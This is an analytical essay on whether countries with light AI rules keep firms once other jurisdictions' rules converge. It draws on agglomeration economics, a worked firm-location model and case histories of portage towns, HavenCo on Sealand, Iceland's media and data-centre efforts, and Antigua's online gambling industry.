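# Do lenient early AI jurisdictions keep their advantage once other countries' rules converge?

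## How an early lead in lenient rules could last or fade

A permissive jurisdiction is a country, state or territory whose rules are much lighter than those of its rivals. Governments have long used light rules to attract business that could just as easily settle elsewhere, such as ship registration, banking and online gambling. Some now make a similar offer to companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI), hoping that an early start will grow into a lasting industry. But rivals can copy light rules, and a large market can press a small one to give them up. How much of the industry remains after that depends on why the firms came and what they would lose by leaving.

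### What a government offers

A government can lighten its rules by letting companies release AI systems without a licence, leaving safety testing to their judgement, limiting their liability for harm, or loosening privacy and copyright law so that training data costs less. Argentina's current offer to AI firms is of this kind. A milder version is the regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, and the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to provide one for AI. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that member states that move early do so partly to become a launchpad for AI businesses, but doubts that the attraction is strong. A sandbox under the Act cannot relax the law for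 participants, and a firm that completes the programme must still prove that its product complies.

The rule advantage is the yearly value to a firm of being under the lighter rules instead of a rival jurisdiction's. It includes the compliance costs that the firm saves and the profit from selling sooner or from selling something that the rival forbids. The firm's customers often live elsewhere. Regulatory arbitrage means basing a firm or an activity where the rules are lighter while serving customers in other countries, and it works only as long as those customers' governments allow it. They can stop it with a customer-country rule, which is a tax or licensing requirement that applies where the customer is, wherever the supplier is based. Such a rule can remove the rule advantage even if the lenient country's law stays the same.

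Rules can converge upward, when the lenient place tightens its rules, or downward, when its rivals loosen theirs. In a small example of loosening, China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft. For a firm that could operate lawfully in either place, only the size of the gap between the rules matters, not the direction of convergence. The direction does matter for a firm whose product is legal only under the lenient rules, because upward convergence would end that business and downward convergence would let it return to its home country.

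Agglomeration, the gain firms get from being near similar firms through shared workers, suppliers and know-how, can offset the loss of the rule advantage. If it has grown large enough by the time the rules converge, firms stay because leaving would cost them more than they would gain, an outcome called lock-in. If it has not, the place has had only a novelty gain, income that lasts only as long as its rule advantage. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring real activity, meaning local jobs, value added and equipment, because registrations, licences and booked profits can pile up in a place where hardly anybody works.

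### Increasing returns and clusters

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gives the standard model of how a small early lead can grow by itself. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. There are two types of adopter, equally likely to arrive next, and each naturally prefers a different technology. Every adoption also makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters. At first each type chooses the technology it prefers, so market shares fluctuate with who happens to arrive. Once one technology is far enough ahead, the value added by its extra adopters outweighs the other type's preference, and every newcomer chooses it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* restates the proof that this always happens eventually when returns increase for both types.

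The model can be applied to places by treating countries as the technologies and firms as the adopters. Suppose a firm would prefer the rival country by €0.5m a year, and each firm already present in a country is worth €10,000 a year to a newcomer. The newcomer will then choose the lenient country once that country leads by more than 50 firms. Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the efficient one, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it. Both conclusions give a government reason to start early. But Arthur's adopters choose only once, whereas a firm can move later. A lead large enough to attract the next newcomer may therefore be too small to keep existing firms when the rules change.

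In his 1991 article on increasing returns and economic geography, Paul Krugman showed that industry can cluster in a region that has no natural advantage. In the variant he later used with Richard Baldwin, two regions have the same tastes and technology, some producers can move between them, and manufactured goods are costly to ship. When producers gather in one region, residents there pay less for goods because fewer are shipped in, which attracts more producers. The newcomers also spend their incomes locally, which enlarges the local market. But producers in the same region compete for the same customers, which discourages clustering. As shipping gets cheaper, this competition weakens faster than the two attractions do. Once shipping is cheap enough, an even split is no longer stable, and all of the mobile industry ends up in one region. Either region could become the centre, because the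 two start out identical.

Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2004, then asked what such a centre can charge. They call the established region the core and the other the periphery. Producers earn more in the core than they would by moving out alone, and the ratio between the two real incomes before tax, written Ω, measures what the authors call the agglomeration rent. Producers stay in the core as long as

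Ω(1 − t) ≥ 1 − t*,

where t is the core's tax rate and t* the periphery's. If Ω were 1.25 and the core taxed at 30%, the left side would be 0.875, and the periphery would have to tax below 12.5% to pull anyone away. Equal rates are thus far from necessary.

Tax rates are set in a three-step game in which the core sets its rate, the periphery responds, and producers then decide where to locate. The periphery can either accept having no industry and set the rate that suits it, or undercut the core by enough to attract all the industry. Foreseeing this, the core picks the highest rate that still makes undercutting not worthwhile for the periphery, much as a monopolist keeps its price just low enough to keep a competitor out. The core keeps its industry and, if agglomeration is strong, still taxes at a higher rate than the periphery. If the core sets its rate too high, it may lose its industry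 for good, because the departures destroy the advantage that kept the other producers there.

European figures loosely fit this picture. From 1965 to 2000, corporate tax revenue was a larger share of national income in Germany, the Benelux countries, France and Italy than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. The gap widened until the mid-1980s, even as trade barriers fell. Baldwin and Krugman call the measure crude, and the pattern could have other causes.

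The theory favours a lenient AI jurisdiction only if it already has the cluster, and a newcomer with light rules usually starts as the periphery. The extra return from being in the cluster is greatest when trade is fairly open but still costly, and it disappears when shipping is free. Software crosses borders at almost no cost, so an AI cluster has to depend on shared workers, suppliers and know-how, which this model leaves out. In the model, a common tax rate halfway between the core's and the periphery's harms both governments, but a minimum rate just below the lower of the two helps the core and leaves the periphery no worse off, because it removes only the threat of undercutting. If the same is true of safety rules, established centres have reason to press for minimum standards, which places that rely on undercutting have reason to fear.

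### When a firm stays

The same comparison can be made for a single firm. Let A(n) be the yearly benefit of having n similar firms nearby in the lenient place, which may be called the haven, and A(m) the benefit of m such firms in the rival cluster. Let M be the one-off cost of moving and d the discount rate, so that dM is the moving cost expressed as a yearly sum. Let R be the rule advantage. A firm already in the haven stays as long as R + A(n) + dM is at least A(m). When the rules have fully converged, R is zero and the condition becomes

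A(n) + dM ≥ A(m).

A firm still in the rival cluster must pay the moving cost to come to the haven, so it moves only if R + A(n) − dM is greater than A(m).

An invented example shows how much these two conditions differ. Each neighbour is worth €10,000 a year, and the rival cluster stays at 300 firms, so A(m) is €3.0m. Moving costs €5m, or €0.4m a year at a discount rate of 8%. The rule advantage is €2.5m a year after any extra fees that the haven charges. With 100 firms in the haven, A(n) is €1.0m. A firm in the rival cluster moves, because moving is worth 2.5 + 1.0 − 0.4 = €3.1m a year and staying is worth €3.0m. Once the rules converge, the same firm goes back, because staying in the haven is worth only 1.0 + 0.4 = €1.4m a year, including the avoided moving cost, compared with €3.0m in the rival cluster. The haven keeps its firms only if it has at least 260 of them by then, since 2.6 +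 0.4 = 3.0.

Convergence need not be complete to do damage, as the thresholds at different sizes make plain.

| Firms in the haven | Yearly benefit of neighbours | Rule advantage above which rivals' firms come | Rule advantage below which firms leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €1.0m | €2.4m | €1.6m |
| 150 | €1.5m | €1.9m | €1.1m |
| 200 | €2.0m | €1.4m | €0.6m |
| 260 | €2.6m | €0.8m | €0 |

At 100 firms, companies start to leave the haven when its rule advantage drops from €2.5m to anything under €1.6m. Each departure then makes the haven worth €10,000 a year less to every remaining firm, which leads more to leave. No firm arrives or leaves when the advantage is between the values in the third and fourth columns. This band is always €0.8m wide, twice the yearly moving cost. A haven within it can look stable for years, yet a single further reform could cause its firms to leave.

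The example also doesn't explain how the haven gets its first firms. With none there, it would need a rule advantage above €3.4m to draw anyone from the rival, so €2.5m would attract nobody. The first 90 or so firms would need another reason to come, such as subsidies, a local university or an unusually large gain from the light rules. The figure of 260 also assumes that the rival cluster never shrinks. If every firm the haven gained after its first 100 came from the rival's 300, the two would balance at 180 and 220, and 180 firms would be enough. Congestion would have the opposite effect, since the two-hundredth neighbour probably adds less than the tenth and raises rents.

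Time matters as much as size. To grow from 100 firms to 260 within five years, the haven must add 32 a year. Firms that expect convergence will hesitate to pay €5m to move for an advantage that is about to end, which makes it harder for the haven to grow enough to last. The entry condition above spreads the moving cost over an indefinite stay. Over a five-year stay, the annual cost is about three times as high, roughly €1.25m, and the firm in the example would not move.

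### The worth of a temporary gain

A government may still benefit from an industry that later leaves. Suppose 100 firms each bring the host €0.5m a year in taxes, fees and local wages, or €50m a year in total, for five years. Discounted at 8%, that income is worth about €200m. The same annual income forever would be worth €625m, so five years provide almost a third of that value. A sixth year would add about €31m.

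The €200m does not subtract the host's own costs, which include a regulator and perhaps subsidies, power lines and repairing its reputation with larger neighbours. Counting wages also overstates the gain to the extent that the same people would have found other work. Still, a government that spends €30m to earn a five-year novelty gain of this size has made a good bargain even if every firm then leaves. A government that spends €400m is relying on lock-in to recover its money, so it needs to know how often lock-in happens.

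### Towns that outlived their portages

The best evidence that a place can survive the loss of its founding advantage comes from American river towns. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied towns at portages, where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland, usually around rapids. They focused on the fall line, the geological boundary in the south-eastern United States that marks the last rapids before the sea. Richmond, Virginia, is typical. Boats from the tobacco country upstream had to unload at the falls of the James River, and ocean-going ships could go no further up, so trade and then finance grew there. Richmond survived after canals and railways made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century.

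A single surviving city is weak evidence that an early advantage lasts, because it can be picked after the outcome is known. Bleakley and Lin therefore counted every point where a major river crosses the fall line as a portage site, whether or not records show a trading town there. They compared areas within 15 miles of these points with other areas in the same river basin, which shared the river and the gentle terrain but lacked the rapids. They also controlled separately for being near a river and near the fall line.

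The portage advantage had disappeared by the twentieth century. In 1880 the average fall-line county held 13.1% of the water-transport jobs along its river, and by 1930 it held 2.6%. Yet in 2000 the census tracts near portage sites were still about three times as densely populated as comparable tracts. Their lead in density was larger in the second half of the twentieth century than before 1870, when portage still had some value. Sites that began with a stronger advantage also tend to be denser today. A river basin 10% larger upstream, which once meant more trade to handle, goes with roughly 4% higher density at the falls. Augusta, at the falls of the Savannah, is about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which sits on a much smaller river and was briefly the state capital.

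Portage towns may have lasted because their old investments have yet to wear out, in which case they should have more housing, road or rail than their population warrants, and should be shrinking. Or people may simply want to live near other people, and the rapids determined which of many similar sites they gathered at. Bleakley and Lin found little sign of surplus housing or transport after controlling for population density, and in 1990 fewer than 15% of houses in portage counties were over 50 years old, against 20% in other counties. They prefer the second explanation, but concede that some unmeasured asset could still play a role. Portage towns that had more literate populations and a wider mix of industries in 1850 also grew more afterwards, which suggests that depending on a single industry is a risk for an AI haven.

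Other evidence suggests that history has weaker effects. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japanese cities returned to their pre-war growth paths after wartime bombing. Bleakley and Lin attribute the contrast to terrain, since Japan's mountains and harbours make some sites much better than others, while sites along a southern river are much alike.

Light rules resemble a portage only when firms have to do the work on the spot to benefit from them. Cargo had to come ashore at a portage, so the town needed porters, warehouses and merchants there. The advantage then faded over decades, which gave the town time to find other work, and no rival cluster of 300 firms stood within reach, so A(m) was small. A licence may require only a registered office and a local director. Its holder can leave the engineers in the rival cluster, benefit from the neighbouring firms there, and keep the licence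 for as long as its value exceeds the fee. When the rule advantage ends, the holder has no reason to keep paying and has little to move. Legislation can also end the advantage on a fixed date.

### How other governments respond

Governments consider each other's rules when choosing their own. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), treat this as a game between states and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules, for instance by serving the market from abroad. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to suppliers abroad, and companies that find this too costly can withdraw. The game can end in four ways: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion, or withdrawal.

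They describe four more outcomes between countries, each with a different effect on a haven's rule advantage. In the first, many national regimes coexist and governments tolerate some arbitrage, so the advantage lasts. In the second, states harmonise their rules by treaty or mutual recognition, which is convergence in the ordinary sense. The third is the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply one large market's strict rule everywhere because separate versions of a product cost too much; the haven's law stays light, but its firms no longer use it. The fourth is fragmentation, where each country insists on its own regime and a company must build a separate product for each market or stay out of it. Light rules at home then help only with domestic sales, which are very small in a small country.

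Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment selectively, with states asserting control where it matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperating in blocs where shared rules benefit them. They argue that governments can avoid arbitrage only by accepting some fragmentation, and vice versa. They read the American executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several earlier safety and transparency requirements, as an invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States. But the United States is unusual among permissive jurisdictions because it already has the largest AI cluster and a huge home market. A small country that copied the order would still lack these advantages, which matter more than the order itself.

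If their forecast is right, rules in customers' countries threaten a small haven more than imitation does. The haven would lose its advantage even if its rivals kept strict laws forever, provided that they enforced those laws against foreign suppliers. It is doubtful that they would. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so kept the European Union's data protection law from being fully applied. A country can evidently have an advantage over another with the same statute if it seldom enforces that statute.

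### Do AI firms move for lighter rules?

Much of the argument about AI havens assumes that companies will move. Tshilidzi Marwala wrote in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* in March 2026 that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might take their work to places with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive edge. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the American trade association ACT | The App Association, warns more confidently that capital and talent "will migrate" if the United States copies European regulation of digital markets.

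An earlier version of the case draws on offshore finance. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that produces election misinformation through a holding company in Bermuda, licenses its algorithm from Ireland, rents a data centre in Brazil and books its profits in Guernsey. Ships are the nearest physical parallel, because Panama and Liberia register a disproportionate number of them under light rules. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can choose light rules for something as large and easy to track as a ship, software will be even harder to control.

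The parallel is persuasive as evidence about evasion, but much less so about where industry locates. Ships under the Panamanian flag do not usually operate from Panama. In Nussbaum's own example, each country gets only a share of the business, and the share that goes to Bermuda and Guernsey exists mostly on paper. Neither Marwala nor Nussbaum names an AI company that has relocated to escape regulation. The better-documented reaction is to hold back a product, which does not require moving any engineers. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for a time in 2023, and Meta and Apple delayed AI releases in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

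Abiri (2025), the main sceptic, disputes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country can win a durable lead in AI by removing safeguards. Abiri notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a public ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI. Cheaper training, open publication and researchers who change jobs spread know-how quickly. Abiri also argues that regulated markets attract investment because clear rules reduce uncertainty.

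A lead in model quality can vanish while the companies stay where they were, so the shrinking gap is no evidence that a cluster will disperse. It does suggest that firms gain less from being near each other when ideas travel so fast, which lowers both A(n) and A(m). The claim about investment is harder to judge. Much of the research Abiri cites on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental law, and Abiri's own figures put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The United States had both the largest cluster and comparatively light rules, and the totals can't separate their effects.

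The record of sandboxes in financial technology comes somewhat closer to a test. Studies that Ahern cites found that venture investment tended to rise where regulators introduced one. That is a correlation, and sandboxes involve supervised testing, which may appeal to investors because it makes the law clearer rather than lighter. Ahern also notes that there is little empirical work on whether sandboxes achieve their aims. On present evidence, light rules clearly affect where companies release products and register subsidiaries, but it is still unclear whether they lead companies to move their laboratories.

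Older industries have records that continue after the rule advantage ended, which AI does not yet have. Three questions allow their histories to be compared. The first is what the place gained at the peak, in public revenue and jobs as well as licences. The second is what ended the advantage: rivals loosened their own rules, pressure made the lenient place tighten its rules, or a rule in customers' countries made its law useless without changing it. The third is what real activity remained some years later, when firms that had come only for the rules had had time to leave.

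## HavenCo on Sealand: a data haven that never formed a cluster

A data haven is a place with good computer infrastructure and very light rules on what people may store or publish. The idea dates from the 1970s, when governments began to regulate databases of personal information and some companies responded by shipping their records to countries with looser laws. Many governments then restricted the transfer of personal data to such countries.

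The best-known attempt to build a data haven was HavenCo, a company that American entrepreneurs launched in 2000 on a disused gun platform in the North Sea. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) tells its history from company documents, British government files and the founders' later accounts.

### A platform that claimed to be a state

Britain installed the platform, Roughs Tower, in 1942 to defend the approach to the Thames against aircraft. Its deck, 120 feet by 50, stands on two concrete legs about seven miles off the coast. In the 1960s, Britain's territorial waters extended only three miles, so the platform was outside them. Roy Bates, a former army major who ran an unlicensed radio station, occupied it at the end of 1966. In September 1967 he declared it the Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince.

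The following year his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working nearby, and prosecutors charged both men with firearms offences, but an English court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Grimmelmann reads the ruling narrowly, to mean that Parliament could have applied the Firearms Act to the platform but had not. Sealand's advocates have treated it as proof of independence. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, and no country officially recognises Sealand. British officials left the family alone because they saw no pressing reason to use force.

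This uncertain status attracted Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, who shared the hope of many libertarian programmers in the 1990s that technology would make censorship unenforceable. Hastings already ran a data-haven company on Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. But Anguilla prohibited pornography and gambling, a court order could close a company there, and Hastings complained of corruption. On Sealand the founders expected to have a say in the law. They predicted revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

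HavenCo offered to host online casinos, pornography and company records that no court could subpoena. It refused to allow spam, hacking, child pornography or laundering drug money. Lackey said customers wanted "a different set of laws they can comply with". The founders also promised armed guards and server rooms full of nitrogen, which nobody could enter without breathing equipment.

### About ten customers

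The launch made the cover of *Wired* and brought worldwide publicity, but HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. One or two employees lived on the platform. The nitrogen was a myth, and the company kept visitors out of the leg that supposedly housed the servers because there was almost nothing to see. In 2001 its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, so ten customers on that plan would have paid $90,000 a year in total. HavenCo told a reporter in 2002 that it was profitable, but Lackey later said that it had only covered its cash costs while other debts built up.

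HavenCo's connection to the Internet was poor. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then its service provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The founders had planned for Britain possibly cutting the cable, but the bankruptcy did more damage than any government did. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead of the cable carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. When attackers flooded it with traffic, customers sometimes went offline for days.

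HavenCo's relations with the Bates family also broke down. The company had agreed to pay Sealand large sums on a schedule based on an expectation of quick profits. Michael Bates, by then regent for his father, did not insist on the payments until late 2001, when an adviser to the family began to interfere in technical decisions and worry about Sealand's image. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from legally bought DVDs, showing each film to one viewer at a time. The family refused because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand.

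Lackey then decided to leave. In November 2002 he agreed that Sealand would take over HavenCo, restructure its debts and let him resell its services. By his account, which he made public at a hackers' conference in 2003, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his personal computers and never paid the $220,000 it owed him. Michael Bates disputes this and says that he too put a lot of time and effort into the company for almost no return.

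HavenCo adopted much stricter terms under the family's control, and by 2007 these banned copyright infringement. A fire in 2006 did about £500,000 of damage to the platform, and British rescue services responded without charge. The company's website went offline in 2008.

### Why so few customers came

Grimmelmann argues that most of HavenCo's potential customers did better by either obeying the law or ignoring it. Professional criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card. People who copied music illegally had free file-sharing networks such as Napster, which had started a year before HavenCo. Publishers of controversial material could usually find a large country that allowed it, as when American servers carried hate speech prohibited in European states, or European servers carried gambling prohibited in the United States. Lackey estimated that HavenCo charged ten times as much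 as comparable hosts on land. Its only publicly confirmed customer, the Tibetan government in exile, was using a host in Arkansas by 2012. A small haven therefore competes, for each activity, with the most permissive large country, which can leave it with very little legal advantage.

Moving data to Sealand also did not put its owner beyond the reach of courts at home. If a firm kept its email there to avoid subpoenas, a court could still order it to produce the messages and jail its managers for contempt if they refused. To escape, the firm would have had to move its whole business out of the country, and the platform had no room for it. One HavenCo customer, which sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM minicomputers, settled a lawsuit with IBM in 2005.

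Gambling sites also generally had to set up a company in a country to take payments from players there, and once they had one they usually rented servers there too. "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks", Lackey concluded. Banks and card companies need access to large markets and therefore obey the governments of those markets. The United States also used this dependence against gambling sites in Antigua. Governments can put the same pressure on network operators, and Sealand had so few connections that any government could easily have blocked them.

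HavenCo's customers were still subject to their home courts and dependent on their banks. These two constraints probably mattered more than the satellite link, because more money would have bought HavenCo a better cable but would not have removed either constraint.

### The law that HavenCo needed

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two American law professors, had earlier attributed HavenCo's failure to national governments' power over banks and other intermediaries. Grimmelmann considers this true but incomplete, and argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. Its founders rejected national laws on Internet speech because they trusted no government to protect that speech. Yet they relied on international law to keep Britain away from Sealand, and on Sealand's own law to stop the Bates family from seizing the company. No other state was willing to defend Sealand's claim to sovereignty,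 and within Sealand the prince made the laws and had the final say in any dispute. The founders had thought the family was unlikely to break its contract because HavenCo would control Sealand once its staff had moved in.

After the takeover, Lackey could have sued in another country. But a court that could enforce a contract against Sealand could also have enforced copyright or gambling law against it. Winning would have destroyed the legal immunity that HavenCo was selling, as Lackey acknowledged.

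This argument explains how the founders lost their company better than why they had only ten customers. Sales had been weak for two years before the takeover, and a more scrupulous prince would not have attracted many more customers. Still, a large client would have had good reason to stay away, because a government that answers to no court cannot credibly promise not to take the servers a client's business depends on.

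Even at HavenCo's height, Sealand had gained only one or two resident workers and a promise of payments, most of which never came. Converging rules did not end its advantage, since Britain passed no law against the company and land-based hosts were already cheaper. The Bates family did tighten the rules, partly for fear of foreign pressure, but the business was stagnating by then, and a few years later nothing was left. Because no similar firms ever gathered on Sealand, A(n) in the staying condition was always zero. We can therefore learn little from the case about whether an established cluster would survive convergence, though it does show that light rules alone may fail to start one.

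### Was Sealand too odd to count?

Some of HavenCo's troubles came from being on a platform at sea. Supplies came by boat, and the state consisted of one family and its friends. But any data haven would face trouble from home-country courts, payment firms and cheaper hosts. Anguilla has a real population, government and courts, yet by 2012 neither Hastings's old company there nor an older data-haven firm still offered hosting. Similar businesses did survive elsewhere in the Caribbean.

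Iceland is a better test than Sealand. Grimmelmann contrasts the two because Iceland has a police force, a public that supports press freedom and a parliament that dates from 930. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, campaigners including WikiLeaks drew up the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative (IMMI) to gather the strongest legal protections for publishers and their sources in one country. IMMI's *Iceland to become International Transparency Haven* describes the plan as the reverse of a tax haven.

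Iceland's parliament adopted a resolution to this effect on 16 June 2010. Thórhallsson (2010) reports in *Resolution on the Protection of Freedom of Expression and Information* that its sponsors hoped to attract international media, start-ups and data centres. The parliamentary committee that examined the proposal was more cautious and did not intend to create a haven outside international law. Its members thought Iceland needed to regain its neighbours' trust after the crash, and noted that the cables to Europe were sometimes unreliable and that Iceland had no power over other countries' libel laws.

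HavenCo's history suggests basing a data haven in a state solid enough to protect a firm's property. But such a state usually has treaties and a reputation to protect as well, which limits how unusual its rules can be. *The Economist*'s technology blog, quoted in Big Think's *Risk in Icelandic Media Haven?*, argued similarly that a single democracy can hardly "stand too far outside of international norms".

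Even a full set of new Icelandic laws would have given foreign publishers only partial protection. Nieman Lab's *Iceland update* (2010) noted that an organisation's assets and records in Iceland might be safe from foreign judgments, but that servers there could not shield it completely. Icelandic courts could still help publishers in a way that Sealand never could. In April 2013 the Supreme Court ordered the local partner of Visa and MasterCard to lift its block on donations to WikiLeaks.

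The government was slow to turn the resolution into law. According to IMMI (2012), a committee of specialists was still working on it after two years, and Freedom House (2014), an American organisation that rates political freedom, judged progress very slow. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2015* (2015) records that bills on whistleblowers and data retention reached parliament only in March 2015. Birgitta Jónsdóttir, the politician who sponsored the initiative, estimated that 50 to 70% of it had become law, in an interview reprinted in Law in Action's *Iceland as a Privacy Haven*. In the same article, the Icelandic journalist Jón Bjarki Magnússon called it "a bit like a fairy tale".

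### Cheap power and cold air

Data centres came to Iceland anyway, apparently as a separate effort from the media initiative. Verne Global, whose customers include BMW, broke ground on its Icelandic site in 2009, before parliament adopted the resolution, although the online magazine Inverse presented the data centres and the initiative as parts of one national ambition. Johnson (2019), in *Emplacing Data Within Imperial Histories*, an anthropological study based on twenty months of fieldwork, describes Iceland's stand at a trade fair in Germany, where officials advertised the country with pictures of waterfalls and figures on energy efficiency. In *Where Cloud Is Ground*, Johnson (2023) interviewed a developer who had chosen Iceland for its climate and energy.

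Electricity is the main running cost of a data centre, and cooling usually uses much of it. In Iceland, the outside air provides a large part of the cooling. TechHQ's *How environmentally friendly are Iceland's data centers?* puts the total power use of data centres there at 1.05 to 1.2 times what their computers need. Johnson also lists tax breaks, legislation and fibre-optic connections among the influences on where developers build, so the law probably played some part. But two operators in Iceland, Borealis and atNorth, also have data centres in Finland, and atNorth has others in Sweden and Denmark. Those countries also have cold climates, but they don't have Iceland's media initiative.

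The industry is still growing. Landsvirkjun, the state-owned power company, agreed to supply atNorth's site in Akureyri with up to 12 megawatts from the second half of 2026 (Landsvirkjun, 2025). In June 2026 it sold Borealis another 12 megawatts for its campus at Blönduós, and ArcticToday's *Borealis and Landsvirkjun sign a 12 MW power purchasing agreement* links the growth in demand to AI. At full load all year, the two contracts would supply about 210,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 1% of the just over 19 million that Iceland produced in 2020, according to IT Pro's *Why Icelandic data centres are the 'greenest in the world'*.

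Hosting servers doesn't necessarily create many jobs. In 2015 Magnússon reported on a foreign-backed server farm that, in Johnson's summary, made the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000 a month and employed five Icelanders.

Cheap power and cold air are like the rapids at a portage town in that a firm benefits only if it puts its equipment there. Other countries cannot take these advantages away by changing their laws, but they can offer cheaper power. AtNorth's contract in Akureyri runs for five years, and the company already has sites in three other Nordic countries where it could expand instead.

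## Antigua: online gambling after the United States closed its market

Three years before HavenCo opened, Antigua and Barbuda began selling licences to online casinos. The Caribbean country had about 70,000 people, courts, banks and a good fibre-optic cable, so it avoided most of Sealand's handicaps. A series of hurricanes hurt its main industry, tourism, in the four years to 1999, and Bloomberg News reported that Antigua developed online gambling to boost the economy. Under a 1997 law, a casino licence cost $100,000 a year. In return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Virtual Casinos' Cash In on Lax Rules in Antigua*, firms got very little regulation, anonymity, and no tax on income or capital gains. Most sites operated from small villas and obscure offices.

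The customers were mainly American. The Wire Act, a US law of 1961, prohibits businesses from taking certain bets over telephone lines and similar networks, and the Department of Justice held that it covered the internet. A bookmaker in Antigua could serve these customers from a convenient time zone. The business was cheap to start. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) cites a typical online casino that cost $1.5 million to develop, employed 17 people and made a 24% profit margin, while American resort casinos cost up to $300 million and made 8% to 16%. A firm that small can also leave easily, and by August 1997 several Caribbean islands were competing for the same business, with licences priced from $20,000 to $100,000, according to OffshoreAlert's *Caribbean islands target offshore gaming industry* (1997).

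### How big was the industry?

At the industry's peak in 1999, Antigua had up to 119 licensed operators and an estimated 3,000 gambling jobs, according to government figures reported by the Bermudian newspaper The Royal Gazette. Wages came to $12.9 million and licence fees to $7.4 million, and the government put the industry at about 10% of national income. Other claims were higher. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Protecting US casinos from competition* (2003) put the earlier workforce at about 5,000. In 2004 Antigua's ambassador Ronald Sanders said in the Las Vegas Sun's *U.S. loses WTO ruling covering online gambling* that gambling supplied about a sixth of the government's $200 million revenue. That would be about $33 million a year, more than four times the 1999 licence fees.

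These numbers shrank when Antigua had to defend them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears trade disputes between governments. According to the arbitrator's decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), Antigua replaced the figure of 3,000, which had included indirect jobs, with its gambling regulator's count of the 1,014 people whom licence holders employed directly in 2001. Wohl gives a figure of 1,900 for the same year, also from the regulator, which may include some indirect jobs. Antigua conceded that it could not trace the source of the 10% claim. Wages and fees came to about $20 million in 1999, or 3% of an economy of roughly $680 million.

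Betting revenue, meaning stakes minus winnings, is harder to measure. Global Betting and Gaming Consultants put Antigua's at $1.63 billion in 2001, or 46% of the world's online total. This revised down the $2.39 billion it had published months earlier. The arbitrator also looked at listed gambling companies, which earned an average of about $446,000 per employee. At that rate, 1,014 employees would have brought in around $450 million. Antigua itself received far less than even that, because foreigners owned most of the firms and the firms bought most of their advertising, computers and financial services abroad.

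### Prosecutions and payment blocks

American enforcement began in 1998, when federal prosecutors charged 21 US citizens connected to offshore betting sites with breaking the Wire Act. One of them, Jay Cohen, a former stock trader, ran World Sports Exchange from Antigua and had 10,000 customers. The others pleaded guilty, stayed abroad or had their cases dropped, but Cohen went home to contest the charge. A court convicted him in 2000 and sentenced him to 21 months in prison. Wohl describes him as the first person convicted in the United States for running an offshore gambling site. The industry peaked a year after the charges, but by 2001 the number of licensed operators had fallen from 119 to 93.

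Prosecutors could reach American banks more easily than operators who stayed abroad. Visa and MasterCard had developed codes that let banks recognise and refuse gambling payments (Las Vegas Sun, *Analyst lowers estimate for online gaming industry*). Bank of America, Chase Manhattan and other large card issuers began blocking these payments. Citibank, with about 12% of the American card market, resisted for longer, according to Mondaq's *Citibank promises to block online gambling credit card charges*. It gave in on 14 June 2002 after an investigation by New York's attorney general. Zagaris (2002), in *Citibank Blocks Use of Credit Cards for Internet Gaming*, attributes the decision to pressure from the state and the threat of prosecution for aiding illegal gambling.

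The third step was the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006, which made it a crime for a betting business to accept card payments, cheques or transfers for illegal online bets. The House of Representatives had passed a similar bill in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Internet Gambling*, 2002).

The table lists these steps alongside the figures for Antigua. The licence counts are from The Royal Gazette and Wohl, and the other figures are from the WTO arbitrator's decision.

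| Year | American enforcement | Licensed operators | Direct jobs | Estimated revenue | Share of world online revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | First charges the year before | 119 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | Cohen convicted the year before; banks start blocking | 93 | 1,014 | $1,630m | 46% |
| 2002 | Citibank agreement | – | 328 | $1,693m | 39% |
| 2003 | | 28 | 431 | $1,185m | 21% |
| 2004 | | – | 492 | $1,145m | 13% |
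| 2005 | | – | 628 | $1,138m | 10% |
| 2006 | New Act in October | – | 442 | $1,086m | 7% |

Two-thirds of the jobs disappeared in 2002, the worst year for employment, as the payment blocks spread. Licence fee revenue had fallen to about $1.8 million by 2003. The average operator paid a little over $60,000 in both 1999 and 2003, so the government lost income because operators left, not because it cut its fees.

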